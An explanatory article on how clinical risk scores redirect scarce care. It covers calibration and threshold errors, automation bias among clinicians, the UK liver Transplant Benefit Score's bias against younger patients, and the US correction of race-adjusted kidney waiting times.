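# Clinical risk scores that redirect patient care: how errors are detected, who is told, and the evidence on automation bias in hospitals

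## How a risk score moves care between patients, and how clinicians can err in relying on it

A clinical risk score is a number, computed from a patient's data, that estimates the chance of an outcome or the benefit of a treatment. The outcome might be death on a transplant waiting list, a heart attack in the next ten years, or an infection becoming dangerous overnight. Older scores mostly come from regression, which relates an outcome to several measurements at once, and many newer ones come from machine learning, which can fit more complicated patterns. For example, ADNEX estimates the probability, before surgery, that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between an extensive and a conservative operation, and doctors outside cancer centres can use it to decide whether to refer a woman to one.

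Hospitals have good reason to want risk scores, since nobody can hold a thousand patients in mind and compare them. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) also cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials in which computerised decision support improved both the process of care and patients' outcomes. But when there is not enough care for everyone, a wrong score can cause misallocation, where staff pass over one patient and give care or attention to another who gains less from it.

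### Ranking, thresholds and alerts

A risk score most plainly moves care between patients when it ranks them. If there are too few donor livers or clinic places for everyone who could use them, the patients with the highest scores get what is available. Only the order matters, so adding ten points to everyone's score would not change who receives a liver. But an error that affects only some patients can change the order, moving some up and others down.

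Doctors can also set a threshold and flag, treat or enrol patients who score above it. The value of the score then matters as well as the order of patients. If the treatment is a cheap tablet in ample supply, a wrong score harms only the patient it describes, who goes without the tablet or takes it unnecessarily. If the treatment needs a clinic appointment and appointments are scarce, the threshold starts to work like a ranking, because each patient wrongly placed above it takes an appointment that another patient could have used.

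Alerts direct staff attention, which is scarce. Software recalculates the score as new results arrive and messages a nurse or doctor when the score crosses a threshold. When one of them spends ten minutes on a false alert, another patient on the ward loses that time, but no list records which patient.

### One place, two patients

A hypothetical health system cares for 1,000 people with heart failure and can offer 30 of them a year of home visits from a specialist nurse. A score estimates each patient's chance of an emergency admission within the year, and the 30 patients with the highest scores get the visits.

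Anna ranks 30th, with a 41% chance of admission, and is the last patient on the list to get visits. Bernard ranks 45th, with 34%. Then one of Bernard's laboratory results is entered in the wrong unit, which raises his score to 46% and moves him up to 20th. Everyone he overtakes slips one position, which makes no difference to nearly all of them, but Anna is now 31st and gets no visits. She is the displaced patient, the one who loses a place, an organ or attention because the score ranked someone else higher.

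Suppose the visits would have cut Anna's chance of admission from 41% to 26%, a benefit of 15 percentage points, while they cut Bernard's from 34% to 28%, a benefit of 6 points. The harm done by the error is the difference:

loss = benefit the displaced patient would have had − benefit to the patient who took the place = 15 − 6 = 9 percentage points.

If the same fault produced 100 swaps like this one, the health system should expect about nine more emergency admissions than with correct scores. Counting Anna's 15 points alone would overstate the harm, because Bernard benefited somewhat from his visits.

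The subtraction can also give zero or a negative number. If the visits had been worth 20 points to Bernard, the wrong unit would by luck have sent the nurse to the patient who would benefit more. This can happen because the score measures risk, and the patient at highest risk is not always the one with the most to gain. Some patients are too ill for home visits to help. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) tested selection by risk against selection by estimated benefit. In simulations with a fairly accurate estimate of benefit, selecting by benefit gave better results unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping people at high risk, however little those people gained. But real datasets often contain too little information to estimate who benefits, which helps explain why selection by risk remains popular. Some scores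 are even further from measuring benefit because they predict a proxy outcome, a measurable quantity such as cost, instead of what matters, such as need.

### Accurate on average, wrong at the line

Would the usual accuracy checks pick up Bernard's error? The most common measure of a score's accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, which equals the share of all such pairs that the score ranks correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1.0.

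If 100 of the 1,000 heart patients go on to an emergency admission and 900 do not, there are 90,000 pairs of one patient from each group. Bernard overtook 25 people, so his error can have reversed at most 25 pairs and moved the AUROC by at most 25/90,000, or 0.0003. A worse fault that lifted all twenty patients ranked 31st to 50th past the 25 people directly above them would change who got 20 of the 30 places, but it would shift the AUROC by no more than 500/90,000, or 0.006. The AUROC barely moves because nearly all the pairs involve patients far from the cut-off, whose order did not affect who got a place.

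The AUROC also fails to detect errors in calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a score is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk have the outcome. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although even a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had a high AUROC of 0.91, but the number of cancers was 23% higher than the sum of its predicted probabilities.

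A score that is calibrated on average can also misdirect care. Imagine a score that runs four points too low for every patient at one hospital and four points too high for every patient at another hospital of the same size. The errors cancel, so the average prediction matches the average outcome. If the two hospitals share a list for one scarce treatment, patients near the cut-off at the first will keep losing places to patients at the second. Checking calibration separately at each hospital would reveal the errors, and Van Calster and colleagues give separate plots for subgroups as one way to do this.

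When care depends on a threshold, an error in the score matters if it moves a patient across that threshold. Doctors often set the ADNEX threshold at 10%, which implies that they accept up to nine extensive operations on women with benign tumours for each one on a woman with cancer. At that threshold, raising a woman's estimated risk from 60% to 70% doesn't change her care, but lowering it from 11% to 9% could mean she doesn't get the operation she needs. A measure called net benefit uses the same trade-off to assess the score. It takes the share of all patients whom the score rightly flags and subtracts the share it wrongly flags multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold; at 10% this factor is one ninth. In the test on 894 women, ADNEX rightly flagged 414 and wrongly flagged 164, so its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9) = 0.44. Giving every woman the extensive operation would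 have had a net benefit of 0.43.

So using a score can be only slightly better than using none, and poor calibration at the threshold can make it worse. When places are limited, a wrong flag should count as even more harmful, because the harm includes the care that the displaced patient misses.

Two more measures describe what happens at a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score flags. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the outcome. The two can differ widely when the outcome is rare. Another invented score flags 80% of the patients who will have the outcome and 10% of those who won't. A hospital runs it on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will have the outcome.

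| | Will have the outcome | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 16/20, or 80%. PPV is 16/114, or 14%, so staff answer about six false alerts for every true one. False alerts outnumber true ones because the healthy group is so large, and a tenth of 980 is much more than four fifths of 20. ADNEX flagged 36% of the women without cancer, compared with 10% of the healthy group for the invented score, yet 72% of its flags were right because nearly half of the women in that study had cancer. A hospital told only that a score "catches 80% of cases" therefore can't tell how many false alerts its nurses will have to answer. Many false or useless alerts also cause alert fatigue, in which staff pay less attention to later alerts.

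### Why the displaced patient is hard to see

Anna receives no wrong drug or operation, so her record contains no event for anyone to investigate. All 30 nurse places are full, as they would have been anyway. Bernard is pleased with his visits, and he will probably count as one of the programme's successes, since his chance of avoiding admission is now 72%.

If Anna is admitted to hospital, her admission doesn't prove that not getting the visits caused it. Of 100 patients in her position, 41 are admitted without the visits. With the visits, 15 of those 41 would have stayed out of hospital and 26 would still have been admitted. Examining the patients can't reveal which 15 were harmed, because nobody knows what would have happened to each of them with the visits.

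A patient's own doctor is badly placed to notice a fault in a risk score. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, observes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge calibration across a population. Somebody has to decide to compare the score's performance over many patients. Local validation means testing a score on the hospital's own patients, before or after it goes live. A hospital can also run the score in silent mode, on live patients but hidden from staff, so that it cannot yet affect the care and outcomes used to judge it. Even a score that passes may drift, meaning that its performance changes because patients, practice or data have changed. Once a fault is found, a look-back, which is a review of past patients to find and correct the fault's effects, may reach some of the people it harmed.

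### Automation bias, and good advice that goes unused

In most hospitals, a clinician sees the score and decides what to do, and can in principle go against it. Whether this protects patients depends on how people treat advice from a machine. Psychologists studied this in aviation before anyone studied it on hospital wards.

Automation bias is giving automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. Researchers working with NASA named the pattern and began to study it as cockpit computers took over planning routes and diagnosing faults. In *Automation bias*, a study of pilots flying simulated flights in airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for errors people make when they let automated cues replace their own search for information. The bias produces two kinds of error: commission errors, in which people act on wrong automated advice, and omission errors,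 in which they fail to act because the system gave no warning.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that separated the two. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights in which they had to track a target, watch a set of gauges and report their position on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed doing. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed six times to give a needed prompt, and six times it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

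Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students watching the same gauges without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one participant followed none. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, because the aid was usually right. They estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was 94%. They followed it even though they thought it failed roughly three times as often as it did, which suggests that a printed warning about a score's limits may not be enough.

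These were students in a cubicle earning course credit, so the effect may differ in size among doctors. But the pattern also appeared in medicine. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) noted that most research finds better overall performance with clinical decision support, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* later found both commission and omission errors among people prescribing with computer alerts. Reduced checking seems to be part of the mechanism. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that participants checked prescriptions less with decision support, and that less checking was associated with more errors when the support was wrong.

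*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, finds that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Clinicians face competing tasks on most shifts on most wards, so they are likely to monitor a risk score poorly. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care quality, warns that when a system seldom errs, clinicians may grow less vigilant and miss the few errors it does make. Improving a score may therefore make clinicians less likely to catch its remaining errors.

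Clinicians can also make the opposite error and ignore correct advice. An override is a clinician's decision not to follow a score or an alert, and it may be correct or mistaken. Alert fatigue can lead to mistaken overrides, and confidence in one's own first impression may do so too. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed, scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for the model working alone. Good advice was apparently available but did little to improve the physicians' scores. They may have dismissed it or phrased their questions badly, but the trial did not test why.

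Both failures matter because regulators rely on the clinician as the safeguard. In *Clinician in the loop*, an essay in *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, and calls the assumption behind this fragile. The essay gives the example of a thyroid nodule that a doctor takes for a benign cyst and an AI tool marks as highly suspicious. Accepting the output may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means extra documentation, a patient to reassure, and liability if the tool proves right. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) likewise warn against relying on human vigilance to keep these systems safe. Janhonen and colleagues go further and argue that if nobody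 could weigh what went into a recommendation in the time available, the algorithm has in effect replaced the clinician's decision, regardless of how its vendor describes it.

Overriding a score helps only when the clinician has information that the score lacks, such as findings from an examination or a conversation, and the time to use it. Telling clinicians to override more often therefore does not solve the problem. Suppose a score is wrong for 5 patients in every 100, and a doctor who cannot tell which ones overrides it for 20 of the 100. On average, she corrects one error and rejects correct advice for 19 patients.

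When a score wrongly ranks one patient above another, even a well-informed clinician can catch only half of the error. The nurse who visits Bernard might find him fitter than his score implies and ask for a second look, which would avoid a commission error. Anna's doctor receives no score or alert to question, so to get Anna her place, the doctor would have to look for patients the system left out.

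## The UK liver score that sent organs from younger to older patients

Before March 2018, a liver donated in the UK usually went first to the transplant centre that served the donor's hospital, and the doctors there chose one of their own patients. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, the doctors matched blood group and size and then picked the sickest patient. A patient's chances of a transplant therefore depended partly on where they lived. On 20 March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme put adults from the whole country on one list and ranked most of them by their Transplant Benefit Score.

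There are too few donor livers for everyone on the waiting list. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 815 people were waiting on 1 April 2023 and another 1,148 joined over the following year. Only 884 of them, or 45%, had a transplant in that time. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the new ranking should increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. Deaths fell at first, but the score also moved livers from younger patients to older ones, and patients with liver cancer rarely received one in the score's first three years.

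### From two predictions to one offer

The scheme covers livers from donors who died after a brain injury. Staff first offer each liver to patients who will not live long without a transplant, then to a few small groups, such as children with a rare liver cancer and people who also need a heart or lungs. If none of them takes it, staff offer it to patients on the main adult list. Nine in ten of the livers that reach this list are offered to people with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver, and staff use the score to rank these patients. The rest are offered by waiting time to patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, which can severely reduce quality of life but are unlikely to cause death soon.

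The score combines 21 facts about the patient with seven about the donor. The patient facts include age, sex, the reason for the transplant, blood results, the number of tumours and whether the kidneys need support. The donor facts include age, cause of death, body mass index, diabetes and whether surgeons will transplant the liver whole or split it between two people.

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two statistical models that turn these facts into a score. The first, M1, estimates survival on the waiting list, meaning the patient's chance of still being alive on each future day without a transplant. The second, M2, estimates the same chances after a transplant. Adding up the daily chances gives the number of days that the patient can expect to live within a set period, and the score is the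 difference between the two totals:

The Transplant Benefit Score is the number of days a patient is expected to live over the next five years with the offered liver, minus the number expected over the same period without a transplant.

The score is the number of extra days a patient can expect to live over five years (1,826 days) if they receive the liver. A patient who can expect to live 1,600 days with it and 600 without it scores 1,000. A computer calculates the score for every compatible patient, and the one with the highest score gets the first offer. If that patient's doctors turn the liver down, staff offer it to the next patient. Because the donor's characteristics affect the score, the order can change with each new liver.

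### The years beyond the horizon

Dina, 30, and Edward, 64, are invented patients who could both use the same liver. Edward is much closer to death. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose everyone knows exactly how long each would live.

| | Dina, 30 | Edward, 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life with this liver | 35 | 12 |
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 0.75 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 32 | 11.25 |
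| Years with this liver that the score counts | 5 | 5 |
| Gain within five years | 2 | 4.25 |
| Score in days | about 730 | about 1,550 |

Dina would gain nearly three times as many years from a transplant as Edward, but he gets the liver because his score is more than twice hers. The score counts only survival within five years, so it leaves out 30 of the years she would gain and seven of his. Her score would still be 730 even if the transplant let her live to 90. It would exceed Edward's only if she became so ill that she had less than nine months to live without a transplant.

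However, the lifetime figures overstate what Dina loses if another liver becomes available in time. She can wait three years and Edward can't wait one, so treating him first may save both of them, while treating her first means he dies. This is a good reason to put urgent patients first, unless new patients like Edward keep joining the list above her or she becomes too ill for surgery before her turn comes.

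Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, point out another effect of the five-year horizon. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so nearly every group can expect to live about 4.5 of those years with a new liver. The score subtracts the time a patient can expect to live without a transplant from this nearly constant figure, so it ranks patients mainly by how soon they would die without one. The designers had adopted the score to take account of survival after a transplant as well, but that half of the calculation made little difference. They chose five years because they had data for that period but not for longer ones.

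### How much age changes the score

Attia, Webb and colleagues measured the effect in a 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, which seven patient groups later cited in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They started with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom Edinburgh's transplant unit had assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the UK list. The researchers combined these patients' ages and blood results with representative synthetic data and modelled the score's survival predictions for each patient. They used UKELD, an older UK score based on four blood tests, as an independent measure of illness. Patients normally need a UKELD score of at least 49 to be listed.

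| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill according to UKELD and the scores that US and European transplant programmes use, yet the older group's median benefit score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of the gap comes from M1, the predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days between the groups. Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days, because the prediction horizon excludes the decades that a 30-year-old might live after the operation.

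Whether the 598 days are right is a question of fact. Older people may well die sooner than younger people with the same blood results, but the researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data may have made the predictions less accurate. One difficulty is that many of the sickest patients get a transplant and leave the list, so nobody observes how long they would have lived without it.

Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer even with a UKELD below 49, which meant they were too well to join the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to reach such a score. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh results support a weaker claim, that many young patients had to be far more ill than an older patient to get the same priority.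 The results come from one unit and partly from synthetic data, so they don't show how many people the score displaced.

Waiting times show that the scheme affected real patients. According to figures that the BBC obtained and the technology news site TechInformed reported, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days before the scheme, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. TechInformed gives the gap afterwards as 156 days in one place and more than 200 in another. The two figures may compare different age groups, but either would be a large increase. Younger patients already waited longer under the old rules, so the score can account for only part of the gap.

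### Why cancer seemed to lengthen life

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter in *The Lancet* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, March 2023), drew attention to a stranger result. As Narayanan and colleagues explain it, M1 predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without cancer. The longer a patient is predicted to survive without a transplant, the smaller the predicted benefit of having one. For example, if a tumour diagnosis raises a patient's expected survival on the list from 600 to 900 days, and expected survival after a transplant stays at 1,600 days, the score drops from 1,000 to 700.

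The designers had fitted separate sets of regression models to patients with and without cancer, using different sources of data. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Neither set included a number for the effect of having cancer, so each could look sensible to anyone who inspected it. To find the fault, somebody had to change only a patient's diagnosis and compare the two predictions.

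Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) replied in the same journal with *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. They worked at the transplant centres in Leeds and at King's College Hospital in London, and one of them, Varuna Aluvihare, also belonged to the group behind the paper by Allen and colleagues. According to a reader's comment beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. If so, it may be right for many of these patients to wait longer than others, but that doesn't explain why the same patient should have a longer expected survival with a tumour than without one.

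Narayanan and colleagues quote an account saying that the score rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer in its first three years, excluding the months when it was suspended because of the pandemic. NHS Blood and Transplant recalculated the estimates in both models on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the launch and five months before the letter appeared. In April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the change had worked.

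### Fewer deaths on the list

The scheme has more evidence in its favour than most risk scores do. Before the launch, Allen and colleagues simulated who would have received each liver, using registry records that they had not used to build their models. They compared deaths on the list and years of life when patients were ranked by M1 alone, by M2 alone and by the difference between them. Ranking by the difference gave the best results. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, survival from the date of joining the list improved, and survival after transplant did not get worse.

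This was a before-and-after comparison, and the score changed on the same day that offering moved from regional to national. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the improvement came from livers reaching very ill patients in regions that previously had too few livers. No trial tested national offering with the old severity score, which would have separated the two effects.

Later results are also less consistent. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that in the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12% since the scheme began. The pandemic fell in the middle of this period, which makes the yearly changes hard to interpret.

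The shift of livers from younger to older patients can also be defended on moral grounds. Attia, Webb and colleagues mention, as background to their modelling, that the mortality rate evened out across the age range after the scheme began. Everyone on the list needs a transplant, and a 64-year-old can reasonably object to a system in which she is more likely than a 30-year-old to die waiting for one. On this view, all patients have an equal claim to survive the wait, however long they would live afterwards, and livers should go to older patients until the risk of dying on the list is the same at every age.

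The patient groups that object to the scheme have a different idea of fairness. One told the 2015 consultation that a young person who dies loses more years of life, and that long waits especially harm people who have not yet built a career or a family. Others care about how patients became ill. Nigel Heaton, a liver surgeon, told the BBC that his younger patients tend to have been born with liver disease or to have developed it early, and did nothing to cause it.

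### Faults in the model and choices of value

Some of the scheme's results were plainly unintended faults, such as a tumour adding to a patient's predicted survival. Another fault arose on 11 September 2019, when an untested change went live alongside new kidney and pancreas schemes and altered how many patients appeared as candidates for each liver. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change eight days later.

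Aiming for equal mortality at every age and giving extra weight to people who have been ill since childhood are both value choices. Better data can show how many deaths or lost years of life each would lead to, but a committee can't choose between them on data alone.

The five-year horizon is harder to classify as a fault or a choice of values. Judged by the official aim of increasing life-years, it is a fault, because it leaves out most of the years that young patients stand to gain. The designers had a practical reason for it, and predictions over thirty years would have been far less certain. It would count as a choice of values if they had announced that they cared only about the next five years. A longer horizon would also raise a moral problem. With a lifetime horizon, Dina ranks above Edward, with 32 years to his 11.25, and Edward dies before the next liver arrives.

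### What patients and doctors knew

The 2015 consultation response, published three years before the scheme offered its first liver, said that capping survival at five years would understate the benefit to younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues found no explanation of why the designers kept the cap, either at the launch or in the 2022 revision. They add that a 2024 paper on the algorithm mentioned the cap as a limitation but did not say that it put younger patients lower on the list.

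Patients heard that a new system was coming. PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), told them in a launch notice to expect a letter. NHS Blood and Transplant also held roadshows for surgeons, transplant coordinators and specialist nurses. Its slides named many of the variables, but that is of limited use for working out whom the score favours. A patient who knows that age is one of 28 inputs still can't tell whether being young helps or harms her, which depends heavily on the five-year horizon.

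Some of the information was also contradictory. The launch notice listed time on the waiting list as a factor in the score. But in a Q&A for patients, introduced by *Your voice matters* (March 2025), the British Liver Trust said that the scheme ignored waiting time in most cases.

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, learned of the score by accident. The *Financial Times* told her story in November 2023, and Narayanan and colleagues retell it. Her liver doctors knew little about how the score worked, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She found out how age affected the score from an online calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and one of the critics in *The Lancet*, had built with his team. She could enter different ages and see the effect without knowing anything about the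 regressions behind it.

Meredith also discovered that no doctor could override her score and she had no way to appeal. A centre could decline a liver for the patient at the top of the list, but the offer then passed to the next person in the ranking, so a surgeon could not move Dina above Edward. Doctors could choose the recipient for some other livers. When every centre had declined a liver for the named patients, it was offered on a fast track, and the centre that accepted it could choose who received it. There were 777 of these transplants in the first seven and a half years. Doctors also choose who gets a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped, and these livers accounted for about a quarter of transplants over the same period.

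Some centres seem to have used their freedom to allocate certain livers locally to make up for the score's effect on younger patients. People with PSC are often diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, and PSC Support, in *NLOS*, its response to the official review of the scheme, calls these livers a lifeline for some of them. It asks NHS Blood and Transplant to leave the livers with the centres until a new ranking has proved fair. But relying on local allocation means that a young patient's chances again depend on which centre she attends and whether her doctors have noticed that she is being passed over on the national list.

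### Changes up to 2026

NHS Blood and Transplant made one more correction to the score after the 2022 revision. On 23 May 2023, it set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although the analysis had found that effect statistically significant. The 2022 and 2023 changes applied only to future offers. Unlike the correction of US kidney waiting times, they gave nothing back to patients who had already been passed over because of the score.

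A formal review of the whole scheme followed, and its draft report of September 2025 went much further. According to PSC Support, the committee recommended that the score stop using age as an unadjusted variable and that patients be ranked by need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. It also proposed an immediate appeals process and a calculator that would let patients and doctors see a score themselves. The committee acknowledged in the draft that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

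Ranking by need could help younger patients considerably, because the two age groups in the Edinburgh study were equally ill by UKELD. But if older patients with the same UKELD die sooner, as M1 predicted, more of them will die waiting under a score that ignores this. A score that counts only survival also leaves out suffering. One patient, who was 27 at transplant, told the patient groups that after a couple of years on the list they had formed a plan for suicide in case life got any worse. The committee recognised that adding quality of life to the score would be difficult, because nobody has a validated way to compare it across liver diseases.

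Progress since then has been slow. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from 3 October that year, lists changes to the number of livers accepted at one time and to the rules for splitting them, but none to the score. In November, the service's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) said that work on the likely impact of the recommendations was under way. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Mumford heads the service's transplant statistics, and Rowe is one of the researchers who reported the cancer anomaly in *The Lancet*. In July 2026, eleven years after the warning about the score's horizon, Mehew and colleagues still described the Transplant Benefit Score as part of the current offering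 scheme.

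## The race adjustment in US kidney waiting times and its correction

After the United States dropped a formula that overestimated Black patients' kidney function, it required every kidney transplant programme to search its waiting list for people the formula had delayed and credit them with the lost time. This went further than the UK's correction of its liver score. AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) calls the effort unprecedented. More than 21,000 candidates received credit, and the transplant rate for Black candidates rose. But when a credit moved a patient up the list, other patients moved down.

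### How the multiplier delayed waiting time

Glomerular filtration rate is the rate at which the kidneys filter the blood. Doctors usually estimate it, in millilitres per minute, from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that failing kidneys clear too slowly. The estimate is called the eGFR. For adults under 60, a normal value is above 90. Patients below 15 eventually need dialysis or a transplant, according to *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR) Calculations* (Poff, 2022), a paper for the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplant waiting lists.

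An adult can join the kidney list at any eGFR, but waiting time starts only when the eGFR is 20 or less or the patient begins dialysis. The start date matters because, other things being equal, patients who have waited longest get offers first.

Two widely used older GFR equations, CKD-EPI and MDRD, multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159 and 1.210 respectively, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*. AP traces the adjustment to 1999 and to studies with few Black participants. Researchers had found higher creatinine in Black participants and attributed it to greater muscle mass, an explanation that HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* describes as a misconception and a stereotype.

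Frank and Grace are hypothetical patients who have both just joined the list with an unadjusted eGFR of 18. Grace is white, so her laboratory reports 18 and her waiting time begins. Frank is Black, so his laboratory multiplies 18 by 1.159 and reports 20.9. This is above the cut-off of 20, so his waiting time does not begin until he starts dialysis or his unadjusted value falls to about 17.25, which the multiplier raises to 20.

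The length of the delay depends on how fast a patient's kidneys are failing. An eGFR that drops by three points a year takes 11 months to fall from 20 to 17.25, while one that drops by one point a year takes nearly three years. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that they reached an eGFR below 20 sooner when it was calculated without the multiplier. Another study, summarised in DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation*, put the median delay at half a year.

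The multiplier could also harm patients long before they joined the list. A doctor who saw a falsely reassuring eGFR might delay sending the patient to a kidney specialist, who might then delay a transplant referral. Removing the multiplier ended the difference in treatment, but it did not make eGFR precise. Zelnick and colleagues found that commonly used estimates corresponded poorly with directly measured kidney function.

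### From a ban to a review of every list

Laboratories typically printed two eGFR values on the same report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, so nobody had to uncover the multiplier. In 2021, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation without race. The OPTN then banned race-based equations for its own purposes from 27 July 2022. The ban was not retrospective, so a patient like Frank could start his waiting time under the new rule but did not regain the months he had lost.

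The OPTN's minority affairs and kidney transplantation committees proposed returning that time. They first planned to make the review voluntary because they expected programmes with long lists to object to the work. But most commenters wanted it to be compulsory, so that a patient's chance of a credit would not depend on whether their programme took part. The board approved the compulsory version in December 2022, and it took effect on 5 January 2023. Programmes had until 3 January 2024 to complete the review.

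To qualify, a candidate had to be recorded as Black or African American in the OPTN's computer system and have a past eGFR above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race adjustment. In Poff's examples, a patient whose reported eGFR of 22 becomes 19 qualifies, but one whose 14 becomes 11 does not, because the race-adjusted value was already below the cut-off. As evidence, a programme could submit an old laboratory report showing both values, or an old report with a recalculation.

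Programmes could recalculate with any race-free equation, although the choice can affect the result. In UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing 'race adjustment' may improve kidney transplant odds*, the researcher Ku says that a new equation using creatinine and a second blood marker, cystatin, was still associated with racial differences in waiting time before dialysis, while the new equation using creatinine alone was not.

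Some committee members wanted to exclude patients already on dialysis, arguing that patients of any race can be referred late. Others replied that an inflated eGFR could itself cause a late referral. The committees decided to include dialysis patients whose records showed a value that crossed the cut-off when the adjustment was removed.

To check that programmes complied, the working group first favoured making each one submit a list of all its Black candidates, marked as eligible or ineligible. That would have required another round of public comment and delayed the credits, so the committees settled for a signed attestation. According to Howell's *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (2024), all 230 active programmes signed. But the attestations did not give the OPTN a count of how many patients should have received credit.

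### What patients learned

Programmes had to notify every kidney candidate twice, whatever their race. According to the *Implementation notice* (2023) from UNOS, which ran the network under contract, the first notice announced the review and the second told each candidate whether they were eligible.

A sample letter for transplant centres shows what a first notice could include. It explains that a longer waiting time may improve a patient's chance of an offer, and that eGFR formulas that included race had put Black patients at a disadvantage. It then lists the programme's four duties under the policy and the deadline. The version for Black patients says that the centre's records identify them as Black or African American, that they may be eligible for a waiting time correction, and that the centre needs a laboratory report to prove it. The centre promises to look for the report with the patient's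 doctor or dialysis unit, and gives a transplant coordinator's phone number.

The questions and answers enclosed with the letter compare two 60-year-old men with the same creatinine level. One has an eGFR of 19.2 and can start his waiting time, while the other, who is Black, has an eGFR of 23.3 and cannot. Patients can see from this example, without any statistics, which way the adjustment worked. UK liver patients, by contrast, had been told that age was an input but not whether it helped or harmed them.

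The letter is less helpful to patients who want to know what happened in their own case, because the OPTN did not record which formula each doctor had used. Those patients had to ask their transplant programme. The letter also doesn't mention that crediting one patient with waiting time can move others down the list.

Some patients received the second notice shortly before a transplant. Craig Merritt learned in 2023 that he had gained four years of waiting time and received a kidney a few days later, according to the American Kidney Fund's *Removing race from kidney tests increases Black patient transplants*.

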